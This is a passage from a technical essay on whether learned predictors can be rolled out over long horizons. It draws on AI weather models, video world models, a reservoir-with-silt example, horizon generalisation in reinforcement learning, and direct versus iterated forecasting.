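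Longer steps may help for another reason. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from 2023, has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each on its own and found that the 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and the hourly one for 2.0. They attribute the gap mainly to the data. Coarse data leave out fast, small motions, so the network learns their average effect on the larger weather without learning how their errors grow. The hourly network also makes 24 times as many predictions, so the error recursion could account for part of the gap.

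They tested this on a system that Lorenz devised later, in which eight slow variables are linked to 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different parts of the data. The network trained on every variable at the finest time step predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than the one trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. Errors grew slowly in networks without the fast variables even at the shortest time step, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The earlier advice to include in the state whatever affects what comes next therefore needs qualifying, since adding snow to the reservoir model should help but adding every ripple might make the forecast worse.

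### Small errors that grow too slowly

Despite this accuracy, the models misrepresent how very small errors grow. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models trained on coarse data, small and large disturbances grew at the same modest rate. Such a model behaves as the formula with a constant λ assumes, so reducing the initial error could extend its forecast horizon without limit. Anyone who used it to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better instruments would overestimate the gain.

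In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in four AI ensembles, including GenCast and ECMWF's. In all four, differences between members spread from smaller weather features to larger ones, as they should. The paper concludes that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales, but its evidence for this is limited. All the runs started from a single date in June 2021. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the four AI ensembles began with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, which was already at its maximum, so there was no rapid growth left to reproduce. NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, was the clear failure. It began with less than a tenth of that spread and did not catch up.

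### Weather beyond the record

A model trained on 40 years of weather has no example of a heatwave that breaks the record for those years. Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2026 that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated how often local records for heat, cold and wind were broken, and by how much. The errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record. The team took this as evidence that AI models have a structural limit.

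Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that this pattern would appear even if the forecasts were perfect averages. Suppose tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The right average is 40, but a test that keeps only the days that reached 42 will find it two degrees too low every time. A fairer test is whether the forecast gave 42 degrees a one-in-three chance. They therefore compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using a score that penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

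For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record. They scored 55 to 62 per cent better at a threshold above the record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum. Ten days ahead, they scored 2 to 10 per cent better at the old record and 26 to 46 per cent better at the higher threshold. The AI ensembles were usually better for cold too. For wind the results were mixed, and the smallest of the four models did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

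The heat results look better than they are. Only 28 observations passed the most extreme heat threshold, and some of those may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the AI ensembles' gain came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. When such heat did occur, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one in forecasts made two days ahead.

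Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, offer more direct evidence on missed events. They found that 39 to 45 per cent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17 per cent for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. They also found that the physics-based ensemble predicted records too rarely, the opposite of what Van Velthoven and colleagues found. However, Wessel and colleagues counted all records, not just the most extreme, and checked the forecasts against a different dataset. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to that dataset, three of their four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the old heat record, though they mostly regained it further out. I would therefore put more trust in the finding that AI ensembles can forecast beyond local records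 than in any of the percentages.

A local record is also a fairly weak test of whether a model can forecast events unlike any in its training data. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Seville, and a model trained on the whole globe can learn from both. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models learn from similar events in other regions, but still list unprecedented extremes among the models' known failures.

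AI models forecast where a tropical cyclone will go better than how strong it will get. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But both that model and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and ECMWF reports the same weakness in its own AI system.

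A version of DeepMind's model built for cyclones has a better record on strength. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reports that about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the model gave US forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would intensify rapidly. According to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026), its training also included records of nearly 5,000 past storms. This may be why it handles strength better. In August 2026 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. It remains unclear how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data, because these tests did not single out such storms.

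### Running for years

With six-hour steps, a ten-year simulation takes about 14,600 rounds. Researchers check whether it stays stable and keeps the right climate, because no one expects it to give the right weather for a particular day in year ten. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the early results as promising and report that AI models trained on the coarse output of detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main statistics.

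They are more worried about *forced responses*, the changes that follow when something outside the system pushes on it, as rising greenhouse gases do to the climate. In simplified systems, learned models that were missing variables failed to reproduce these responses. This concern applies to planning too, because keeping the gate shut all spring is a push from outside.

### Odds are often enough

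Planners can make many decisions without knowing the exact path that events will take. Suppose that releasing water in March would cost the power company £500,000 in lost electricity and would prevent a flood that would otherwise do £20 million of damage. On average, the release saves money if the chance of a flood without it is above 2.5 per cent. The operators don't need to know which day in May the water would reach the spillway, which no forecast made in March could predict.

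Planners need the odds of whole sequences of days. Suppose each day's rain adds a random amount to the lake, with a typical variation of one centimetre. If the days are independent, the total over 30 days varies by about 5.5 centimetres. But wet days tend to follow wet days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further day, the total varies by about 9 centimetres. A model that treats the days as independent could get the range of rainfall right for every day and still greatly underestimate the chance of a flood. This is one reason to prefer an ensemble of realistic runs to a separate forecast for each date.

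The rollout's odds also have to improve on those the operators could calculate from their records. If floods have followed one spring in twenty, the records already give a 5 per cent chance. A rollout adds information only if it captures what is different this year, such as unusually deep snow, or what would change if the operators acted differently.

When timing matters, as in choosing the hour to open a gate before a storm, the planner also needs the path, but usually only for the next few days. It can replan to correct errors. Hurricane forecasters work similarly. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center warns that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, and that specialists have to decide which to believe and how to blend them. DeepMind's model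 now generates 1,000 possible futures for each cyclone, so forecasters can weigh a wider range of outcomes.

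## What it means for a predictor to generalise to longer horizons

Christiano's phrase "if your predictor generalizes" contains at least three conditions, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others. To forecast 10,000 days ahead after learning from 100 days, a daily predictor must first stay accurate when its inputs are its own outputs. Second, it must have learned causes that barely matter from one day to the next but dominate over decades. Third, it must stay accurate in circumstances that arise only later, such as when there is a new technology or a rival has changed tactics.

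### Inputs that no gauge recorded

Suppose the reservoir's predictor takes water level and snow depth as inputs, and its training records never combine a full lake with deep snow because the operators have always lowered the lake before a big melt. If small errors in a rollout push both values up, the rollout could reach that combination by April. The predictor has no training examples there, so its error could be far larger than any in the morning checks. This is a *distribution shift*, meaning that the predictor receives inputs unlike its training data, and here the predictor's own errors cause it.

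The usual training method, *teacher forcing*, supplies the true previous state at every step, so the predictor's training inputs never contain its own errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed gradually replacing the true inputs with the model's own predictions during training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the rule for text, in which each input is the true token with probability 1 − p and a token sampled from the model with probability p. Scheduled sampling improved results on several tasks, and Bengio's team used it in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning contest.

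Also in 2015, Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell proposed a similar method, "data as demonstrator", for predicting physical systems. It rolls the model out alongside a recorded sequence, pairs each predicted state with the true state at the next step, and retrains the model on those pairs. Suppose the lake stood at 40.1 metres on 2 January and 40.2 on 3 January, but the model predicted 40.3 for 2 January. The method adds a training example with input 40.3 and target 40.2, so the predictor learns to return to the recorded path.

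But a lake actually at 40.3 metres would probably have reached 40.4 the next day. The added example teaches the predictor that errors shrink, even if they would persist in the real lake. This could improve forecasts of the recorded path while giving a planner the wrong prediction of what happens if the operators hold back an extra 20 centimetres of water. Scheduled sampling has a similar flaw. If the model generates "cat" where the original has "dog", the original's next word may no longer fit.

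*Clean Forcing* (2026) compares training a model on its own outputs to a 2011 method by Ross and colleagues for learning to imitate an expert. In that method, the learner acts, and the expert is asked what to do in the situations the learner reaches. A forecaster has no such expert. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that, for video, training would need the true continuation of each of the model's predictions, and no such recording exists.

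### Training on whole rollouts

Developers of *interactive video world models* have worked on this problem intensively. The user starts from a picture or a text description and moves through the scene by pressing keys. The model generates the video one chunk at a time, using earlier frames and the user's commands. With 16-frame chunks at 16 frames a second, a minute of video takes 60 rounds of prediction. Most of these systems are *diffusion models*, which start each chunk as random noise and remove the noise in stages.

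*Next Forcing* (2026) describes two widely used remedies. *Diffusion Forcing* gives each training frame its own level of noise, so the model learns to predict from an imperfect history. *Self Forcing* has the model generate a run of chunks from its own output during training, then compares the distribution of the resulting clips with that of a stronger model. Comparing distributions doesn't require the true continuation of any particular faulty frame. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does without the stronger model by adding simulated versions of the model's own errors to the history.

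The evidence that this cures drift is mixed. *PhysStream* (2026) compared the methods using the same starting model and computing budget, and teacher forcing scored best on five of eight measures. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Self Forcing, which used fewer control inputs and only four denoising steps. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that colours still shift and images still blur in systems whose training removed the mismatch. *Rolling Forcing* reports that errors under Self Forcing still build up severely once a video runs beyond the length used in training.

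*LongForcing* (2026), from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, tests whether longer training rollouts help. The team trained versions of a model on self-generated clips of about 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds, then ran each for 60 seconds under keyboard control. The camera's movement matched the command exactly in 42.9 per cent of frames for the 5-second version, 43.2 per cent for the 10-second version and 85 per cent for the 20-second version. But the 10-second version had a lower overall score for following commands than the 5-second version, at 56 against 64.

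This bears on Christiano's expectation that training over longer and longer horizons will gradually remove methods that don't extend to them. Quadrupling the training length helped a great deal, but doubling it did not. The 10-second version also scored worst at generating 30-second videos from text prompts, a simpler task than the minute-long ones. In those tests, each version learned from its own separately trained, stronger model, so a weak teacher could explain the 10-second version's low score.

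*LongForcing* also includes a simple model of why recovery matters. It divides a long video into blocks, where a is the chance that a good block is followed by a degraded one and r is the chance that a degraded block is followed by a good one. If these chances stay fixed, the share of degraded blocks settles at a/(a + r). With a at 2 per cent and r at 10 per cent, a sixth of the blocks are degraded in the long run. With no recovery, every block is degraded from some point on, however small a is. A predictor that makes errors can therefore run indefinitely if it can recover from them.

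### How long video worlds stay consistent

A blurred street can become sharp again and still be a different street. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, therefore measured memory separately from image quality. They gave twelve models a starting image and a sequence of key presses lasting up to 60 seconds. In the memory tests, the keys took the camera out and back again. The researchers reconstructed the scene in three dimensions from the outward and return journeys, and lowered the score if old structures had disappeared or new ones had appeared. The average scores out of 100, for views without a visible character, were:

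| Length of run | Following commands | Image quality | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 82.6 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
| 15 to 30 seconds | 83.8 | 68.1 | 54.5 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 79.6 | 62.2 | 41.3 |

The models kept responding to the keys but lost track of where things were. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 had the best memory at every length, but its score still fell from 80 on short runs to 62 on long ones. Matrix-Game 3.0's score fell from 73 to 30. Across the twelve models, the score on short runs had almost no correlation (0.06) with the proportion lost on long ones. The scores for individual models are rough because there were only 103 memory tests across all three lengths. Longer runs may also have taken the camera further away, which makes the return harder.

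Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *WorldProbe*, had an AI agent explore scenes generated by ten models, choosing each movement based on what it saw. Older models often collapsed abruptly, whereas newer ones declined more slowly and usually kept some minimum quality. But when the camera returned from a new direction, it often showed an entirely different scene. Objects also split, vanished or appeared twice. Runs could last up to three minutes, but average lengths were between 40 and 60 seconds. The researchers also excluded runs with severe faults before scoring, so the results probably make the models look better than they are.

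One of the ten, *AlayaWorld* (2026), trains on corrupted histories and on errors saved from its own rollouts, and it also keeps a spatial record of the scene. It had the best memory score in *WorldProbe*, which the spatial record may explain. But its ratings for sound geometry, intact objects and rich scenes fell as fast as any model's, so training on faulty inputs evidently didn't stop the decline.

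Google DeepMind released Genie 4 as a research preview on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That figure comes from the developer, not an independent test. It also isn't evidence for repetition alone, because a Gemini language model plans steps and checks frames as the simulation runs. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports second-hand that details can still drift in longer simulations. *LongForcing* reports a 24-hour run of its model but includes only snapshots from it, which can't show whether a place stayed the same.

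One or two minutes of consistency is short, but video is especially hard to predict because the latest frames don't show the whole state of the world. If a house is behind the camera, the model must either retain it from earlier frames or generate a new one. A reservoir model with a complete list of inputs doesn't have this problem, and some learned weather models already run stably for simulated years.

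### Silt

Even a predictor that handles its own outputs perfectly may have missed a slow cause. Rivers carry silt into reservoirs, where it settles and takes up room, so the same volume of water stands a little higher each year. Suppose silt raises the level by 0.05 centimetres a day, while rain and releases move it up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that nothing pulls the level back towards a usual value. The silt's effect grows in proportion to time, and the random spread grows with its square root:

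| Days | Rise from silt (cm) | Random spread (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 |

A predictor that ignores the silt has an expected one-step squared error of 1² + 0.05² = 1.0025, only 0.25 per cent more than the error of 1 for a predictor that includes it. Using upstream rainfall to explain 1 per cent of the daily random variation would reduce the network's training error by four times as much, but would hardly improve the forecast for day 10,000. One-step training therefore does little to make the network learn the effect of the silt, and techniques that reduce overfitting may remove what it does learn.

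The silt is still detectable in the data. After n days, the average daily change has a standard error of 1/√n centimetres, so the drift equals two standard errors when 2/√n = 0.05, or after 1,600 days (about four and a half years). Even then, the estimate has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because it is as likely to fall below 0.05 as above it. Detecting the silt by comparing the two predictors' squared errors on new data takes longer. The difference averages 0.0025 a day with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its average reaches two standard errors after 6,400 days.

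From their ten years of records, the operators could estimate the drift to within about 0.03 centimetres a day. Over 10,000 days, that error would grow to more than 3 metres either way on a predicted rise of 5 metres. Hourly readings wouldn't help, because the precision depends on the length of the record, not the number of readings. Data from other lakes would help if the lakes silted up at the same rate and had independent weather. A thousand such lakes would supply 1,600 lake-days in less than two days. Real lakes silt up at different rates and neighbouring lakes share their weather, but pooling data across lakes is still the best case for learning slow causes from plentiful short-term data.

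Training on longer rollouts would penalise the network more for leaving out the silt. Over 100 days, the omission adds 25 to an expected squared error of 100, an increase of 25 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for a single step. Longer rollouts make the network use information that it can leave out in one-step training, but they don't add any, since ten years contain only 36 separate stretches of 100 days.

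Sometimes short records contain no trace of the long-run pattern. *LongForcing* proves that two processes can look identical in every window of a given length and yet never produce the same longer sequence. For example, two climates might each produce three-day sequences of wet and dry days, one always with an even number of wet days and the other always with an odd number, with every permitted sequence equally likely. Any two consecutive days are wet-wet, wet-dry, dry-wet or dry-dry equally often in both climates, so two-day records can't be used to distinguish the climates, however many there are. The third day depends on both earlier days, and a predictor given only the previous day's weather can't learn that. If the state included everything that affects the next day, one-step records would in principle be enough.

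### Conditions that arise only later

After 9,000 days, the silt might reach the outlet pipe and block it. Even if the predictor had learned the exact rate of silting, nothing in the early records would show how the lake behaves with a blocked outlet. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues more generally that physical systems keep changing, and that the most important events, such as rare failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data.

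A broader dataset can help here. Data from a thousand reservoirs may include several blocked outlets, much as global weather data includes hotter days than London has ever had. But broader data doesn't help with developments that are new everywhere. If cheap batteries change when electricity is valuable, power companies will release water at different hours, and past records from every reservoir in the world will show only the old release times. A predictor trained on how earlier technologies spread might do better than one trained only on lakes, but it would need inputs that a daily model of water levels doesn't have.

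Opponents who adapt are harder to predict, because they respond to the forecasts. Suppose the power company uses its predictor to hold back water until the electricity price peaks. Rival companies might take a year to notice, then start selling just before the peak and lower the price. Records from before the company used the predictor contain no such response. Tests over 100 days wouldn't reveal it either, since the rivals need longer to adapt.

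### The log-scale comparison

Christiano compared moving from weeks to months and years with giving a model the numbers 11, 12 and 13 after it has handled 1 to 10. If each number counts doublings of one day, 10 means 1,024 days and 13 means 8,192 days, or about 22 years. The comparison works if each doubling changes the problem in much the same way as the one before.

The silt example shows when this is true. The typical change in level over n days, from both causes together, is √(n + (0.05n)²) centimetres. Going from one day to two multiplies it by 1.42, and going from 32 days to 64 multiplies it by 1.47. A learner that had seen only 64 days, and applied the latest factor to every further doubling, would predict a typical change of about 1.3 metres over 8,192 days, but the true figure is 4.2 metres. With 1,024 days of data, the latest factor is 1.77, and the same method predicts 3.3 metres.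 This forecast is reasonable because the silt's effect overtakes the random spread at 400 days, within the range the learner saw. Extrapolating on a log scale can therefore work when the cause that will dominate has already begun to show.

It works much less well for events that haven't begun. Suppose that important new developments arrive at random, on average once every 2,000 days. The chance that none arrives is 95 per cent over 100 days and less than 1 per cent over 10,000. Doubling the horizon from 100 days to 200 adds an average of 0.05 new developments, while doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 2.5. For each doubling to add the same number, new developments would have to become rarer as the plan went on, and there is no reason to expect their rate to depend on when the plan began.

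Christiano could reply that a planner need not foresee these developments if it can observe them and replan. This is a good defence of the claim that a system can act well over long periods, but he would be conceding that the original rollout doesn't extend that far.

### Learning from short trips

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) tested whether policies that learn to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. These policies choose each action using a learned estimate of the distance from the present state to the goal, d(s, g), rather than by rolling out a predictor. In the version that generalised best, the network's design guarantees that its estimates satisfy the *triangle inequality*, so the estimated distance to a goal is never greater than the estimated distance to a waypoint plus the estimated distance from there to the goal.

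If the estimates are also correct for short trips, this gives a way to extend them to longer ones. The right first move toward a distant goal is the same as the right first move toward a suitable waypoint on the way, and the policy can already reach the waypoint. Myers and colleagues prove that if a policy of this kind is optimal for every trip shorter than some distance c, it is also optimal for trips up to 2c, then 4c, and so on without limit.

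In practice, policies succeed less often as the goal gets farther away. On a simple navigation task, the policy with the built-in triangle inequality kept about 80 per cent of its success rate each time the distance doubled, while several policies that used straight-line distance between learned representations kept about 50 per cent. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals within 10 metres and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods did much better than others, but none generalised perfectly.

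If a policy keeps at least half of its success rate each time the distance doubles, its success rate added up over all distances is infinite, because each doubling also covers twice as much new ground. That total makes the result sound better than it is, since the chance of reaching any particular goal still falls towards zero as the goal gets further away. Going from 100 days to 10,000 takes 6.6 doublings. A system that kept 80 per cent of its success rate at each doubling would end up with 23 per cent of its original rate, and one that kept 50 per cent would end up with 1 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for plans lasting decades, so the figures only illustrate how fast moderate losses accumulate.

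The proof also assumes that the short trips cover every state, and Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states that the policy has never seen. This assumption can hold in a maze, where every corridor on a long route is also part of some short one, but it fails for the reservoir because no 100-day stretch of its early records includes an outlet blocked by decades of silt.

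## Other ways to reach a long horizon

The operators could forecast next January's water level without running a daily model 365 times. They could use *direct prediction*, which goes from today's state to the target date in a single step. They could also repeat a model with longer steps, such as weeks or months. Or they could train a forecaster to predict its own next forecast, so that they can check each prediction against that next forecast long before January.

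### One jump instead of many

A direct predictor for the reservoir takes the level on 1 January and the planned gate settings for the year, and outputs the level on the following 1 January. None of its outputs become inputs, so errors can't compound. But the function is harder to learn, because it has to capture the combined effect of 365 daily gate settings, while a daily predictor only has to learn the effect of one setting over one day. *Beyond Myopic World Models* describes direct prediction as moving the difficulty of a long horizon from running the model to training it.

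The yearly predictor also has few independent examples. Using overlapping years barely helps, because the year starting on 1 March and the year starting on 2 March share 364 days of weather.

The lake above the weir shows how much accuracy this loses. Each day, the lake's distance from its usual level is nine-tenths of what it was the day before. Suppose the operators don't know that figure and have to estimate it from ten years of records. For a forecast 30 days ahead, the correct multiplier is 0.9³⁰, or 0.042. If they estimate the daily multiplier by least squares and raise it to the thirtieth power, the typical error in the result is about 0.010. If they estimate the 30-day multiplier directly, the typical error is about 0.051, which is larger than the multiplier itself. The first method is more accurate because it uses the fact that the same daily rule applies thirty times.

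*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) compared direct prediction with repeated one-month prediction on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices. The forecasts were for 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, in most cases starting from 1979, and used only the data up to each forecast date. The repeated forecasts usually had lower squared errors, and their relative performance improved as the horizon lengthened. Theorists had tended to favour direct prediction, because a simple one-month model of an economic series is unlikely to be correct.

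Longer horizons favoured repetition, even though its errors compound. The direct models had little independent evidence about two-year changes, because 44 years contain only 22 separate two-year stretches. The gains from repetition were modest. For wages, prices and money, direct forecasts did better than repeated models that predicted from only the previous few months, but not better than those that predicted from a full year.

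Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Repetition does better when samples are small and horizons are long, but direct prediction may do better when the model misrepresents how the series changes over time.

### When the gauge is unreliable

If the gauge is noisy, repeating a one-day forecast can give wrong results even with unlimited data. Suppose 80 per cent of the variation in the gauge readings comes from the lake and 20 per cent from random measurement error. The best forecast of tomorrow's reading then multiplies the distance of today's reading from the usual level by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The 0.8 allows for measurement error, and the 0.9 is the average share of the lake's true distance from its usual level that remains a day later.

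If today's reading is a metre above the usual level, the best forecast for ten days ahead is 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 28 centimetres above it. The repeated model predicts 0.72¹⁰, or less than 4 centimetres, because it corrects for measurement error ten times, although only the first input came from the gauge. A direct model trained on readings ten days apart would learn the right multiplier.

*Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed this trade-off for linear systems. If the model class is well-specified, repeating a one-step model gives lower error than direct prediction with plenty of data. If the model receives only part of the state, direct prediction can do much better. A follow-up, *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a compromise, a one-step model trained to make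 its whole rollout accurate. In the well-specified case, the ordinary one-step model was the most accurate, followed by the compromise and then the direct model. In the misspecified case, with unlimited data, the order was reversed.

The gauge example shows why the order changes. The direct model can use a separate multiplier for each date. The compromise and the ordinary one-step model must each use powers of a single multiplier. Training sets the ordinary model's multiplier to 0.72 because that works best for tomorrow. The compromise's multiplier could be 0.88, which gives the right forecast for day 10 but is too high for tomorrow.

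Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in a small nonlinear simulation. They also used the predictors to control simulated systems, replanning at every step. In one misspecified case, only the direct predictor kept the system stable, so replanning did not always make up for the one-step model's bias.

In these experiments, the predictors used only the latest observation. Given a month of gauge readings, a one-step model could average out much of the measurement error and so avoid much of the bias. This may also be why the repeated forecasts of US prices improved with a full year of past data.

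Nonlinear models complicate the comparison further. In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) point out that repeating a simple model can let it represent more complicated functions. For example, a model that can square its input can produce a fourth power if it runs twice, but a direct model of the same form can't. They trained very small neural networks to predict two steps ahead on ETTm1, a standard set of readings from electricity transformers. The repeated networks had lower average errors than the direct ones, but their results varied more between training runs. Because the test covered only two steps, it provides little evidence about long horizons.

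### Simulated robots and text worlds

In a simulator, researchers can generate as many long sequences as they need, so direct prediction doesn't face the shortage of examples that put it at a disadvantage on the US data. *Beyond Myopic World Models* introduces a direct predictor trained on horizons of up to 100 steps for four simulated robots. On a humanoid controlled mostly by an expert policy, the predictor's squared error after 100 steps was 5.8, compared with 17.5 for MoSim, a simulator with built-in physics that forecasts step by step. The direct predictor was more accurate in most comparisons, but on a hopping robot taking random actions, MoSim was far more accurate one step ahead, with an error of 0.01 against 0.37.

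The direct predictor became less accurate beyond its longest training horizon. Between 100 and 200 steps, its error rose from 0.27 to 2.7 on the hopping robot and from 3.7 to 18.9 on a walking one, again with mostly expert actions. MoSim did even worse on both robots because its rollouts became numerically unstable before 200 steps. But these results give little reason to think that a direct predictor trained on 100 days could forecast 10,000.

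The researchers conclude that training for long horizons matters more than the network design, so the single jump may not be the main reason for the gains. A rival model that processes the actions one after another also improved significantly when they retrained it on horizons of up to 100 steps.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for language models that predict what happens in text-based simulations. In a simulation of running a company, repetition scored 92.5 out of 100 one step ahead, and direct prediction scored 89.0. Ten steps ahead, direct prediction scored 74.8 and repetition scored 70.3. Which method was better also depended on the horizon in a set of text adventure games, but direct prediction was better at every horizon in a simulation of science experiments.

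The team then built a language model that reads the whole list of planned actions and writes, in one pass, what each action will change. Ordinary computer code applies these changes to a written description of the present state and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers can use the resulting descriptions of every intermediate state in training, but the model never receives one as a new input. Some feedback remains, because the model still reads the changes it has already written while writing the next. This model scored 81.7 at ten steps in the company simulation.

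### Planting a false fact

To test how a mistake persists, Wang and colleagues added a false entry to the description of the company's present state, a recurring loss of $5,000 a week. They kept the planned actions the same and measured how many points each model lost at horizons from one to ten steps:

| Steps ahead | Repeated model | One-pass model, less training | One-pass model, full training |
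|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Average, 1 to 10 | 11.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

An irrelevant false entry had almost no effect on any of the models.

Feedback can explain only part of the difference between 11.1 and 1.7. The repeated model lost more points even at one step, before any of its predictions became inputs, and the fully trained one-pass model had extra training rewards that the repeated model lacked. The one-pass version with less training is a fairer comparison. It lost nearly as much as the repeated model at one step but much less at ten, as one would expect if feedback carries a false fact into later steps.

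The damage to the repeated model's forecast persisted but stopped growing after the third step, so a false entry can spoil a rollout without the exponential growth that the error bound allows. The test does not show whether the one-pass model would respond properly if the company really were losing $5,000 a week.

### Taking longer steps

A weekly model needs 52 rounds to forecast a year ahead, and a monthly model needs 12. Fewer rounds add fewer new errors, but existing errors still grow because the real process magnifies differences. If differences grow by 10 per cent a day, they nearly double in a week (1.1⁷ = 1.95), whether the model takes one step or seven.

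Weekly steps therefore help if the weekly model makes a smaller error over one week than the daily model accumulates over seven rounds. Suppose errors keep their size (L = 1) and the daily model's one-step error is at most 1 centimetre. Its errors could then add up to 7 centimetres over seven rounds. If the weekly model's one-step error is at most 3 centimetres, its error bound after 52 weeks is 1.56 metres, compared with 3.64 metres for the daily model.

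Taking longer steps, like training on longer rollouts, strengthens the training incentive to account for slow causes such as silt. But it leaves fewer separate examples to learn from, since ten years of data contain only 120 months.

A monthly model doesn't predict what happens within each month. An average level of 41 metres in April could include two days when water topped the spillway. The operators could have the model predict April's highest level as well, but they have to decide in advance which details matter. If the model's input for the gate is "open for ten days", the input is the same whether those days come before or after a storm. Keeping the order of the daily settings would allow 2³⁰ (about a billion) different inputs for a single month.

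One solution is to use longer steps further into the future. Seven daily steps, three weekly ones and eleven monthly ones cover about a year in 21 rounds. The forecast is detailed for the next few days, when the operators need to time their decisions, and coarser for later months, which the operators will forecast again before those months arrive. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that a system could learn to group days into weeks and weeks into months. But the model for each step length needs data at that scale, and 100 days of records would provide only three examples of a month.

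Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, reduce the number of rounds but, unlike methods that use coarser steps, still predict every intermediate state. Their model predicts a block of several future states in one pass and feeds its predictions back only to start the next block. The team also trained the model on such predicted starting points. On four simulated control tasks, its average error over 15 steps was between 41 and 96 per cent lower than that of the step-by-step model it was built on, and planning was more than three times faster on average.

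### Learning from the next estimate

If the operators only want to know how much money the reservoir will make, they may not need to predict its future states at all. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, estimates the total future reward from each state using records of single steps. Suppose the reservoir starts the day in state s, earns a reward r, and ends the day in state s′. If V(s) is the current estimate of the total future reward from s, the update rule is

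V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose today's state has an estimated value of £900,000, the day earns £5,000, and the estimate for tomorrow's state is £915,000. With γ = 1, adding the day's earnings to tomorrow's estimate gives a new figure of £920,000 for today's state. If α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to £902,000.

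The operators can learn from each day without waiting for the year to end, and they never feed a predicted state back into a model. However, they update each estimate using another estimate that may be wrong. If a flood brings an unexpected loss, the first update lowers the estimated value of the state just before it. The estimate for the state before that falls only when the system next learns from that earlier step, so a distant outcome can take many updates to affect the estimates for much earlier states.

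Errors also accumulate. Suppose that, in every state, V(s) is within ε of the true average of r + γV(s′). If E is the largest error in V, then E ≤ ε + γE, so E ≤ ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.999, a discrepancy of £100 in each state could produce an error of £100,000. The earlier rollout bound also approaches ε/(1 − γ) as the rollout gets longer, if the stretching factor is γ.

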